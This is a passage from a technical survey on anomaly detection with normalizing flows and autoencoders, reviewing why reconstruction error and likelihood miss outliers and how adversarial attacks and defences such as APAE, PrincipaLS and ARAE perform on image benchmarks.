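The detector failed completely on CIFAR-10. In the experiment, an ℓ2 budget of only 33/255 was always enough to defeat it. Spread evenly over the image, that budget is about 0.6 of a pixel level, a change so small that it might not fully survive being saved with 8-bit values.

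The boundary attack found an undetected error for every CIFAR-10 image it was tried on, whereas only 6% of Carlini–Wagner attacks got past the detector. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which is gradient-based, missed most of these errors, so testing with it alone would have made the detector seem robust.

The MNIST results need the same caution. Fetaya and colleagues describe their MNIST models as robust, and the boundary attack failed completely when every step had to evade the detector. Without that constraint, however, the attack produced undetected errors for 43% of images. According to Fetaya and colleagues, the path from one digit to another crosses a region the detector rejects. The unconstrained attack could pass through this region and sometimes come out on the other side, while the constrained attack could not. A real attacker can run both versions and keep whatever works, so the detector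 protects at most 57% of these digits.

This also explains why the CIFAR-10 results differ. The blending experiment found no rejected region between two photographs, so the boundary attack can move from one to the other without being rejected.

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on much larger flows trained on ImageNet at 224×224 pixels. They rejected images whose likelihood was either too low or too high. To fool this test, the attack added a penalty equal to

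d·(m − log q(x′))²

where m is the median log-likelihood of the training images, q(x′) is the model's density for the attacked image, and d sets the weight of the penalty. The aim is to make the attacked image look as ordinary as possible. The table shows AUROCs for detecting the attacked images when d is 0 and when it is 1,000. A larger β puts more weight on classification during training.

| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | AUROC, d = 0 | AUROC, d = 1,000 |
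|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 91.7% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 77.3% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 65.0% | 37.6% |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 77.6% | 64.9% |

The attack fooled the classifier on at least 98% of the 200 test images in each of these settings. The flow with β = 1 resisted detection attacks best, but its accuracy was about ten percentage points below the 77.4% of ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier. Fooling this flow required image changes about twice as large as those needed to fool ResNet-50, and about four times as large when the attack also targeted the detector.

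The attack was still designed to keep the change small, so an attacker who accepted larger changes might bring the 75.3% down further. When the attack was also designed to maximize confidence in the wrong class, detection stayed above 97% for β = 1 and β = 2, because this moved the codes far from those of normal images. But an attacker has little reason to do that. Even without it, both flows gave the wrong class a probability of almost 100%, compared with about 67% for ResNet-50, so their class probabilities did not reveal the attack either.

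The successful images had uniformly lower contrast than the originals. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that the noise-like changes that fool the classifier lower an image's likelihood, and the reduced contrast raises it again. Nalisnick and colleagues had exposed the same weakness in 2018, when they raised the likelihood of images by pulling pixels towards grey.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

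MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, and the CIFAR-10 model is a much weaker classifier, so comparing them doesn't show why one detector works better. To find the cause, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits are still as easy to recognise, but the flow must now model a photograph as well. In some versions they blurred the backgrounds to remove fine detail.

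| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model was still 98% accurate, but blends of two images no longer became less likely than the originals. It failed in the same way as the CIFAR-10 model, so poor classification can't explain the failure. Fetaya and colleagues attribute it to entropy unrelated to the class. We can predict most of an MNIST image's pixels once we know it shows a 7, but a photograph we know shows a cat can still vary in pose, position and background.

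On plain MNIST, the detection threshold was 1.4 bits per dimension and the average digit scored 1.1, so an ambiguous digit is rejected if it takes only about 300 more bits to encode than the average digit. Photographic backgrounds differ from each other by many more bits than that, so the extra 300 would be hard to notice.

In this experiment, blending two images also blends their backgrounds, which lowers the background contrast and could hide a drop in likelihood caused by the digits. Blending two digits on the same background would separate these effects. If the likelihood then fell by about as much as on plain MNIST, the model would still detect ambiguous digits as unusual, and the problem would be using one threshold for every background.

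### Do class labels help with natural outliers?

Class labels hardly change how well a flow detects natural outliers. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, compared Glow models with and without classes, using CIFAR-10 as normal data. They also tested their own energy-based model, JEM. It treats the outputs f(x)[y] of an ordinary classifier as log-likelihoods with an unknown constant missing, so that

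log p(x) = log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) − constant

The table gives AUROCs. Some rows use likelihood as the score, and others use the probability of the model's top class, where a low value suggests an outlier.

| Model | Score | SVHN | Blends | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow without classes | Likelihood | 5% | 51% | 55% | 57% |
| Glow with classes | Likelihood | 7% | 45% | 51% | 53% |
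| JEM | Likelihood | 67% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Glow with classes | Class probability | 64% | 61% | 65% | 54% |
| JEM | Class probability | 89% | 75% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier | Class probability | 93% | 77% | 85% | 62% |

Adding classes to Glow changed its likelihood results by at most six percentage points, usually for the worse. We would expect a small change because a label adds little information. On blends, the flow's class probabilities did better than its likelihood, and an ordinary classifier's did better still. An ordinary classifier can therefore reject ambiguous images more reliably than a class-conditional flow, even though it doesn't model the images.

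JEM's higher likelihood scores show that not every model combining classification with a density has this problem. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, far more than the flows of Fetaya and colleagues. However, its sampling-based training was unstable and often had to be restarted. Grathwohl and colleagues attacked JEM with PGD and found it considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier, though often less robust than one trained on attacked images. Those attacks targeted its classifications, not its likelihood as a novelty score.

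The larger ImageNet flows showed a similar pattern in 2020. For the model with β = 1, Mackowiak and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.3% for photographs with added Gaussian noise but only 33.0% for photographs with artificial snow. A flow trained without classes scored 94.9% on noise and 38.1% on snow. It averaged 77.5% over 15 types of corruption, compared with 67.9% for the flow with classes.

*MusicDET* (2026), which uses flows to detect AI-generated music and includes a class-conditional version, still describes flows as naturally giving outliers low likelihood. But in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and Svendsen (2026) found that speech models built on continuous flows, which transform data gradually instead of in separate layers, gave outliers high likelihood. To find mispronounced sounds, they replaced likelihood with measures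 of how the flow moves each sound as it transforms the data, which worked better on a benchmark of real speech.

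## Why do autoencoders reconstruct anomalies they never saw?

Autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies well because their training does not penalise doing so. The assumption that they will reconstruct anomalies badly fails even for the simplest autoencoder.

### The linear case

A linear autoencoder multiplies the input by one matrix to compress it, then multiplies the result by another to restore it. When its training error is as low as possible, it is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest.

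Suppose the normal points lie close to the line y = x, centred on the origin, and the autoencoder compresses each point to one number, its position along the line, discarding its distance from the line. It rebuilds the normal point (1.1, 0.9) as (1, 1), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. It rebuilds the anomaly (100, 100) exactly, so the anomaly has zero error and looks more normal than almost any real data point.

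Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, give the general proof. For centred data, the reconstruction of x is xVVᵀ, where the columns of V are the directions that the autoencoder keeps. These columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. For any input of the form a = cVᵀ,

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The vector c can be as long as we like, so there are anomalies with zero error at any distance from the data.

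A density model would detect the anomaly in the example, which reconstruction error misses because it measures only the distance from the line. If the normal points have a standard deviation of 1 along the line, (100, 100) is 141 standard deviations from the centre, and a Gaussian gives it almost no density.

### Beyond the edge of the data

Most autoencoders are non-linear, usually because they contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes prove that such a network can fail in the same way on points along a diagonal. For example, suppose the normal points lie on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), the network's one hidden unit computes h = max(0, x + y + 2), and the decoder outputs (h − 2)/2 for both coordinates. The network reconstructs every normal point exactly, but it does the same for the anomaly (100, 100), where h = 202. It does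 detect an anomaly at (−100, −100), where h = 0 and the reconstruction is (−1, −1).

They have no such proof for ReLU networks in general, but they argue that far enough from the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. If the encoder and decoder still match there, good reconstruction continues outwards.

To test this, they trained small networks with a single latent number on two-dimensional data. Networks trained on one Gaussian cluster or a noisy parabola reconstructed points well outside the data almost perfectly. For the single cluster, the error was lower in that outer region than in much of the area the normal points occupied. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, prevented this extrapolation. But when the data formed two clusters, the sigmoid network had low error in a band between them, and many points there scored as more normal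 than real data. Sigmoids are also harder to train in deep networks.

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of points from that space and measured how well the network reconstructed the resulting images. One image, which resembled no particular digit, had an error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed normal digit had an error of 8.47. (These errors must be summed over all pixels, because pixel values between 0 and 1 can't give a mean squared error above 1.) A network trained on 0 and 1 reconstructed a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

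These images were easier to reconstruct than natural anomalies because the decoder had produced them. The encoder only had to map each one back to roughly the code it came from, whereas no real digit lies exactly on the two-dimensional surface of images the decoder can produce. The experiment proves that undetectable anomalies exist but gives little evidence of how often natural ones go undetected.

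In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven. It reached an AUROC of 86.6%, so it caught most real anomalies but was far from reliable. The digit 1 was among the hard cases, with a low reconstruction error, while the error for 8 was high.

They explain such misses geometrically. Suppose one group of normal points lies on the x-axis and another on the y-axis. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both groups must also rebuild every sum of their points, so it perfectly rebuilds (5, 5), which belongs to neither group. A non-linear network could learn to rebuild only the two axes, but ordinary training does not favor that solution.

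### How wide should the bottleneck be?

An autoencoder's narrowest layer is its bottleneck, whose width is the number of latent values. If the bottleneck is too wide, the network can copy nearly anything. Yamaç and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on high-quality photographs, and it rebuilt even heavily blurred images to within about a fifth of a pixel level. Its average AUROC over 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater images was 50.4%.

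Cai, Chen and Cheng argue in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) that a narrow bottleneck prevents such copying. They prove that if the layers around the bottleneck are linear and have D values, a bottleneck with fewer than D/2 values can't pass every input through unchanged. Any width below D has the same effect, because the product of the two weight matrices has a rank no higher than the bottleneck's width. But a network can miss an anomaly without copying every input. PCA with one latent dimension copies only the points on a line, including the anomaly (100, 100).

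The table gives AUROCs for plain autoencoders of different widths. RSNA is a set of chest X-rays and Brain Tumor is a set of MRI scans, both from Cai and colleagues. The last column comes from *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* by Yoon, Noh and Park (2021). They trained on the MNIST digits 0 to 8 and used 9 as the anomaly.

| Latent values | RSNA | Brain Tumor | Digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
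| 2 | 67.5% | 47.3% | 62.6% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| 8 | 69.4% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 85.9% | 61.4% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 87.1% | 52.5% |
| 128 | 60.5% | 86.5% | 54.6% |

A very narrow bottleneck also hurts detection, because the network then rebuilds normal inputs badly too. Cai and colleagues suggest matching the information in the latent code to the information in the normal data. That explains why the best width varies, but it doesn't give designers a specific width to use. Four latent values work best for the X-rays but lower performance by 16 points on the brain scans, and a designer couldn't find this out without anomalies to test on.

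### Familiar parts and simple images

An anomaly can consist of familiar parts. Yoon and colleagues made some images by joining the top half of one digit to the bottom half of another, and others by blacking out half of a digit. An autoencoder trained on whole MNIST digits detected the joined halves with an AUROC of 76.1% and the half-digits with 52.3%. The autoencoder seems to rebuild each stroke separately, whether or not the strokes form a digit.

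Holding out each digit in turn and training on the other nine gave an average AUROC of 67.7%. The digit 1 was by far the worst, at 13.1%. This could be because its single stroke occurs in other digits or because it is the simplest digit, and this result can't separate the two explanations.

Simplicity alone can make an anomaly score as more normal than the normal data. With CIFAR-10 photographs as normal data, Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder detected random noise perfectly, but its AUROC was only 17.5% on SVHN house numbers and 0.6% on images of a single shade of grey. Likelihood fails on the same images, but reconstruction error has a more direct reason to fail, since an image with little variation has little detail to reconstruct incorrectly. Suppose a photograph's pixels have a variance of 0.06 and the network recovers 90% of it, leaving an error of 0.006. If a house number has a variance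 of 0.02 and the network recovers only 80%, the error is 0.004, so the house number scores as more normal even though the network recovered a smaller share of its variance.

Yamaç and colleagues found an extreme case in a VAE trained on sharp photographs. It reconstructed heavily blurred images with roughly a ninth of the squared error it made on the sharp ones, and its AUROC on blur averaged 13.3%.

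### Anomalies in the training set

All these failures can occur with clean training data, but real training sets often contain a few unlabelled anomalies. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) trained an autoencoder on MNIST zeros with 5% twos mixed in. Early in training, the zeros dominated the updates and their error fell faster. Once the network reconstructed them well, they produced only small gradients, and the twos, which still had large errors, began to have more influence on the updates. When the network converged, after more than 4,000 passes through the data, it reconstructed both digits equally well. Stopping earlier preserved the gap in error but left the zeros poorly reconstructed.

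Contamination may not explain all of the poor detection in these experiments. The autoencoder's balanced accuracy was 69% with 1% twos in the training set and 68% with 0.1%, or about six images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies it catches and the share of normal inputs it accepts. The autoencoder did no better on digits absent from the training set. The long training and the 32 latent values may have caused much of the poor detection on their own.

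Beggel and colleagues' remedy is to remove training images with unusual latent codes and then train the network to reconstruct the most suspicious ones badly. Balanced accuracy rose to 94% with 1% contamination, but an adversarial autoencoder, which is trained so that its codes follow a chosen distribution, had already reached 91% without any removal. This autoencoder had only two latent values and also used the likelihood of the code as a score.

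### Rebuilding from a memory of normal patterns

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, proposed MemAE, an autoencoder whose decoder never receives the input's own code. The network learns a set of N memory vectors m₁, …, m_N during training. It compares the code z with each of them, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, sets the smallest weights to zero and rescales the others. The decoder then receives

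ẑ = Σ wᵢmᵢ

An anomaly should therefore come back looking like normal data. In one example, a network trained on fives turned a nine into a five.

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so ẑ is always a weighted average of the stored vectors. This prevents the unlimited extrapolation of the linear case, but ẑ can still be a mixture of two stored patterns that resembles neither. Keeping only a few weights makes such mixtures less likely.

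The table compares AUROCs with and without the memory. The first four rows come from Gong and colleagues and cover two image datasets, with one class at a time used as normal data, and two surveillance video datasets. The last four rows come from Cai and colleagues and cover medical images.

| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | MemAE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 60.9% |
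| UCSD-Ped2 | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| ShanghaiTech | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| RSNA | 67.5% | 69.6% |
| VinDr-CXR | 56.4% | 56.9% |
| Brain Tumor | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| BraTS2021 | 82.6% | 63.9% |

The gains are small, and the memory made detection worse on both sets of brain scans. Restricting the decoder to stored patterns can also make it reconstruct unusual but healthy scans poorly. A plain autoencoder with the best bottleneck width beat MemAE on all four medical datasets, though Cai and colleagues chose that width based on its detection results.

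### Penalising reconstructed outliers

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues targets the missing penalty directly. It treats the reconstruction error l(x) as the energy of a probability distribution:

p(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω makes the total probability 1. Training to maximise likelihood lowers the reconstruction error on normal inputs and raises it on samples drawn from the model. An outlier that the network reconstructs well has a high p(x), so it should appear among the samples, and the next update will make its reconstruction worse.

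This worked far better than the memory did. The average AUROC on held-out digits rose from 67.7% to 95.5%, and the AUROC on the digit 1 rose from 13.1% to 91.9%. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 17.5% to 92.0%.

However, training can only suppress outliers that the sampler finds. Yoon and colleagues' sampler first searches the latent space for codes whose decoded images have a low error, then refines those images pixel by pixel. With two standard samplers, the average AUROC on held-out digits was about 68%, no better than with a plain autoencoder. The method is also slow, taking more than eight minutes per pass through CIFAR-10 on a single GPU. Its performance still depends on the size of the bottleneck, and for the digit 9, AUROC was 92.6% with 32 latent values but 55.0% with four. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) also aims to make the error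 rise wherever the density of the training data falls.

Yamaç and colleagues make their outliers by distorting normal images. They train the network to rebuild the clean original while keeping its output at least a set distance from the distorted version. On the digits 4, 5 and 7, widening the bottleneck from two to nine values raised the AUROC from 86.6% to 89.3%, and the new training raised it only to 89.7%. Adding a second autoencoder inside the latent space, together with masking and a sparsity penalty, raised it to 92.9%. The method helped much more on degraded photographs, raising the average AUROC from 50.4% to 92.9%. It also detected rain and underwater scenes well, although its training distortions, which included blur and noise, included neither.

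### Distances in latent space

A detector can also check whether the code is unusual. The anomaly (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but its code is 141, far from any normal code. Beggel and colleagues tested both checks with T-shirts as normal data and pullovers as anomalies. Balanced accuracy was 72% using reconstruction error, 73% using the likelihood of the code, and 80% when an image was flagged if either looked abnormal.

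The check fails when the encoder maps an anomaly to an ordinary code. This can easily happen because the encoder discards most of the input. A large reconstruction error may then reveal the anomaly, but an image can pass both tests. Bouman and Heskes' mixture of 0 and 1 had a code at the border between the two classes, close to the codes of normal images. DAGMM, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to both the code and the reconstruction error, averaged 42.3% on Yoon and colleagues' held-out digits, well below the plain autoencoder.

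### Where reconstruction error works

Plain autoencoders still do well on many benchmarks, sometimes better than published comparisons suggest. In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one with default settings and reached AUROCs of 99.5% on Hyper-Kvasir (endoscopy images) and 96.4% on OCT2017 (retinal scans). An earlier paper had reported 83.0% for an autoencoder on OCT2017, and several specialised methods score lower than the new baseline. Cai, Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers had underestimated autoencoders, but also that these two datasets are too easy to be useful tests. They add that reconstructing features from a pretrained network instead of pixels partly solves the problem of reconstructed anomalies, because anomalies stand out more in those features, though small lesions can get lost.

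*GT-PSSM* (2026), a model for anomalies in multivariate time series, got better at detecting them as its fit to the training data improved, so a better fit to normal data doesn't always mean worse detection. Reconstruction error also remains a standard baseline. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes it among its detectors for reinforcement learning but warns that expressive autoencoders can reconstruct outliers.

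Whether an autoencoder reconstructs anomalies seems to depend a lot on how varied the normal data are. On MNIST, plain autoencoders averaged 96.2% when one digit was normal, 86.6% with three digits, and 67.7% with nine. The comparison is rough because the three experiments used different networks, but each extra digit gives the network more strokes to reuse and more gaps between classes to fill. An inspection camera that photographs one product from one angle is much closer to the one-digit case.

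Good benchmark results don't guarantee that a particular network will reconstruct anomalies poorly. Bouman and Heskes found that the regions of false reconstruction depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. They advise users to search each trained network for outliers with low reconstruction error, using projected gradient descent (PGD) when the latent space is too large for a grid search.

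## How easily can an attacker lower reconstruction error?

An attacker can lower the reconstruction error of some outliers with small changes, but raising the error of normal inputs is easier. Attacks that do both reduce the AUROC of plain autoencoders to below 10%, mostly by raising the error of normal inputs.

### What the attacker minimises

To get an outlier x accepted, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

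minimise ‖(x + δ) − D(E(x + δ))‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The change δ appears twice because the detector compares the altered input with its own reconstruction and has no access to the original.

Part of the reconstruction error is the distance between the input and the nearest output the decoder can produce, which no encoder could avoid. The rest arises when the encoder outputs a code other than the best one for that input. An attacker can therefore lower the error by moving the input towards something the decoder can produce, or by changing the input so that the encoder outputs a better code.

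Suppose the decoder can produce only points on the horizontal axis, and the outlier is (3, 2). The best reconstruction is (3, 0), with an error of 2, but a poor code gives (4.5, 0), with an error of 2.5. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move the outlier to (3, 1.5). If the encoder then finds the best code, the error drops to 1.5. It can't go any lower, because the attacker can't move the point more than 0.5 closer to the axis.

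Raising the error has no comparable limit. If the network reconstructs the normal point (3, 0) perfectly, but a tiny change to that input makes it return (10, 0), the error rises from 0 to about 7.

### Which images account for the damage?

In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) measured the two directions separately. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on one class at a time and used the other classes as outliers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten classes, after PGD attacks with budgets of 25/255 on MNIST, 16/255 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

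| Images attacked | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Outliers only | 93.9% | 78.8% | 33.2% |
| Normal images only | 16.7% | 28.4% | 11.1% |
| Both | 5.1% | 8.8% | 3.4% |

An attacker who only wants the wrong digits accepted gains very little on MNIST, even with a large budget, possibly because most wrong digits are far from anything the decoder can produce. On CIFAR-10, the detector barely beats guessing before the attack, so even small reductions in error can rank many outliers below normal images.

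Lo and colleagues recommend attacking both kinds of image because that is the stronger test. It measures overall stability well, but it greatly exaggerates how easily a crafted outlier gets past the detector. The 93.9% figure is also not guaranteed to hold against a better attack.

Attackers can also make the detector less accurate without having its weights, or by changing only a small part of each image. Lo and colleagues crafted images against a different detector and tested them on the autoencoder, which had an AUROC of 79.0% on MNIST and 22.7% on CIFAR-10. Changing only the one-pixel border of each image, by up to 160/255 per value, reduced its AUROC on MNIST to 1.4%. Both attacks targeted normal images as well as outliers.

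### Approximate projection

*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) studied the attack that lowers outliers' scores. The data were sensor readings from an industrial testbed, and the anomalies were readings taken while someone was physically attacking the equipment. The simulated adversary altered these readings to make them look normal. Repeated gradient steps worked better than random changes that were kept only when they lowered the error.

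Their defence, the Approximate Projection Autoencoder or APAE, tries to remove the encoder's share of the error. The encoder first produces a code z, as usual. APAE then holds the decoder fixed and improves the code by gradient descent:

z ← z − α·∇_z ‖x − D(z)‖

After enough steps, D(z) should be close to the projection of x, which is the decoder output nearest to x. APAE then divides each sensor's error by that sensor's typical error, so that a few consistently hard-to-reconstruct sensors don't dominate the score. This feature weighting mainly improves accuracy, while the projection provides the protection against attacks.

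With an exact projection, an attacker who moves the input by ε in ℓ2 distance can raise or lower the unweighted error by at most ε. This follows from the triangle inequality. The old nearest point is at most ε further from the moved input, and the new nearest point is no further away than the old one, so the error rises by at most ε. Applying the same argument to the reverse move shows that the error can fall by at most ε.

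The bound helps only if the gap in reconstruction error between normal inputs and outliers is large compared with ε. On a 32×32 greyscale image, the MNIST budget of 25/255 per pixel allows an ℓ2 change of 3.1. If the attacker alters both the normal image and the outlier, the bound protects the pair only when their original errors differ by more than 6.3.

The inner optimisation does not make APAE hard to attack either. As with likelihood regret, the attacker can run the optimisation, hold the resulting latent code fixed and compute one ordinary gradient with respect to the input. If the error is unweighted, a step down that gradient moves the input towards its own reconstruction.

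Gradient descent may also stop at a poor code, particularly when it starts from one an attacker has corrupted. On MNIST, Lo and colleagues found that attacking both kinds of image lowered APAE's AUROC from 92.5% to 10.4%, only slightly better than the undefended autoencoder's 5.1%.

*Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) later applied projection to ordinary defect detection. It trains a "projecting autoencoder" on industrial photographs and argues that reconstruction methods detect anomalies better the more closely they behave like projections. This benefit is separate from the limit that projection places on what an attacker can do.

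### Cleaning the latent space

Lo and colleagues propose a different defence, Principal Latent Space (PrincipaLS), which discards most of the code before decoding it. Their encoder turns a 32×32 image into a 4×4 grid of positions with a vector of channel values at each. PrincipaLS replaces each vector with one number, its strength along a single learned direction. It then describes the resulting map of 16 numbers as a combination of eight learned patterns. Finally, it reverses both steps to restore the code's original size and passes the result to the decoder.

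The directions and patterns come from principal component analysis and are updated throughout training, then frozen. An attacker can't change them, so only eight numbers can carry information from the input to the decoder. An autoencoder trained on the digit 8 can then turn every input into something like an 8, which leaves a large error on the other digits.

Lo and colleagues combine PrincipaLS with adversarial training. The table compares AUROCs after attacks on both kinds of image. The attack budget for the ShanghaiTech videos is 8/255.

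| Dataset | Undefended | APAE | Adversarial training | PrincipaLS with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.1% | 10.4% | 35.7% | 70.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 8.8% | 17.4% | 36.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 9.7% | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| ShanghaiTech | 3.4% | 4.8% | 16.8% | 22.3% |

Most of PrincipaLS's improvement comes from protecting normal images. When the attacker alters only outliers, PrincipaLS reaches 88.1% on MNIST, below the undefended autoencoder's 93.9%. The two are almost equal on FashionMNIST, and PrincipaLS helps only on CIFAR-10, where it reaches 40.7% against the autoencoder's 33.2%.

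Adversarial training alone does worse against this attacker, at 75.3% on MNIST. Lo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on attacked normal images. Here the training makes outliers easier to disguise, whereas with the flows it only left them unprotected.

Lo and colleagues also tested two attacks tailored to PrincipaLS. Besides targeting the score, one aimed to keep the cleaning from changing the code, and the other aimed to push the cleaned code away from its original value. Neither beat ordinary PGD, which already differentiates through the cleaning. The extra goals seem to have made the optimisation focus less on the score. These results are some evidence that the defence doesn't merely hide its gradients.

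The defence weakens when the normal data are more varied. With both 0 and 2 as normal digits, AUROC fell from 95.4% to 41.2% under attack. The same eight numbers then have to encode two shapes, and the decoder must be able to reproduce both.

### Training the encoder to resist changes

Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, used adversarial training mainly to improve detection of natural outliers. For each normal image x, they search for a nearby x* whose code is as far as possible from that of x. They then train the autoencoder to minimise

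‖x − D(E(x*))‖² + γ‖E(x*) − E(x)‖²

The first term trains the network to rebuild the clean image from the attacked one, and the second keeps the two codes close together. γ is set to 0.1. On unmodified MNIST images, the average AUROC was 97.5%, compared with 95.9% for the same network trained with random noise.

ARAE also resisted a limited attack. With the digit 8 as normal data and only the normal images attacked, Salehi and colleagues report an AUROC of 76% for ARAE at a budget of 0.1, compared with 17% for LSA, another autoencoder. But in later tests by Lo and colleagues, ARAE's AUROC averaged only 13.3% on MNIST at nearly the same budget. Lo and colleagues also attacked the outliers, averaged results over all ten digits and gave every method the same convolutional network, and any of these differences could have contributed to the drop.

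The two teams also disagree about which attack to train against. Salehi and colleagues consider an attack on the code stronger than one on the reconstruction, and found that training against it gave better results on clean images. Lo and colleagues found the attack on the code far weaker when they tested an undefended MNIST autoencoder, which scored 77.3% under that attack and 5.1% under the attack on reconstruction error. These findings are compatible, since training against an attack can help a network learn useful features even if another attack does more damage.

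### Did the defences fail on factory photographs?

Cao and colleagues re-tested both defences in 2024 on the product photographs of MVTec AD, attacking normal and defective parts with a budget of 2/255. Lo and colleagues had used the same dataset and budget but shrunk the photographs to 32×32 pixels. Their results differ considerably:

| Defence | 32×32, before attack | 32×32, after | 256×256, before attack | 256×256, after |
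|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAE | 62.1% | 5.8% | 64.7% | 29.9% |
| PrincipaLS | 63.8% | 24.3% | 46.4% | 16.0% |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. More importantly, neither defence detects defects well even before an attack. PrincipaLS scores below chance at 256×256 even without an attack, so its 16.0% under attack is weak evidence about its robustness.

PrincipaLS was built for a task where an outlier differs from normal images almost everywhere. Reconstructing a 3 as an 8 leaves a large error, but a scratched bottle and an intact one are the same in nearly every pixel. If the decoder receives too little information to reconstruct the bottle accurately, its errors on the rest of the photograph can easily exceed the error from the scratch. Lo and colleagues' plain autoencoder had the same difficulty and scored only 66.7% before an attack.

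APAE was also tested on data it wasn't designed for, since it was built for sensor readings. But poor clean detection doesn't explain its collapse on MNIST, where clean detection was 92.5%. The attack succeeded because of the approximation to a true projection, the size of the budget, or both. Neither re-test shows how APAE would perform on sensor data if the attacker altered normal readings as well.

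A smaller ℓ2 attack, of size 0.2, did much less damage to APAE. Cao and colleagues measured 61.2%, a loss of 3.5 percentage points. The flow-based CFlow lost far more under the same budget. They also attacked APAE with BPDA, which substitutes an easier function wherever a step is hard to differentiate, to check whether APAE's inner optimisation was hiding useful gradients. The results were almost identical to those of ordinary PGD. Their own diffusion-based detector did much better than either defence.

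### Does a successful attack have to change the content?

If a detector accepts only images that its decoder can reproduce, and the decoder can produce only normal images, an attacker should have to make an outlier look normal to get it accepted. Salehi and colleagues illustrate this hope by using gradient descent to lower the reconstruction error of random noise. With ARAE trained on the digit 8, the noise came to resemble an 8 much more than it did with the autoencoder trained on random noise.

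*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) tests a related idea on images crafted to fool a classifier. It uses a capsule network, whose units output vectors instead of single numbers. Each class has its own top-level capsule, whose vector describes how the class appears in the image. The detector reconstructs the image from the winning class's capsule alone, then flags the image if the reconstruction error exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on normal validation images. If the network classifies an image of a 6 as a 1, the reconstruction should look like a 1, so the error should be large.

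Their strongest attack changes the class and lowers the reconstruction error at the same time. On SVHN, it got past the detector, but several of the house numbers had turned into recognisable zeros, the attacker's target class, so classifying them as zeros is arguably no longer a mistake. However, the attack took 100 steps of 0.01 with a total budget of 1, so it could have changed every pixel to any value and replaced the picture entirely.

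Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) used a tighter budget of 25/255 on SVHN and FashionMNIST in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. Their attack alternates between a step towards the wrong class and a step that reduces the reconstruction error, and they tuned the balance for each model and dataset. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector. "Chosen" means the attacker had to reach one randomly selected class, and "any" means any wrong class counted. Both ordinary networks are convolutional. One reconstructs the image from the features for the predicted class, and the other from its whole last hidden layer.

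| Network | MNIST: chosen / any | FashionMNIST: chosen / any | SVHN: chosen / any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 34% / 38% | 30% / 76% | 79% / 98% |
| Ordinary, winning class | 68% / 88% | 84% / 86% | 98% / 100% |
| Ordinary, whole layer | 71% / 71% | 88% / 90% | 99% / 100% |

The capsule network does best in every case, but its advantage almost disappears on SVHN when the attacker accepts any wrong class. Reconstructing from one class usually helps the ordinary network slightly, but it hurt on MNIST when the attacker could choose the class.

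Without the added step to lower reconstruction error, targeted PGD fooled the capsule network on 86% of MNIST images, and the detector flagged all of those images.

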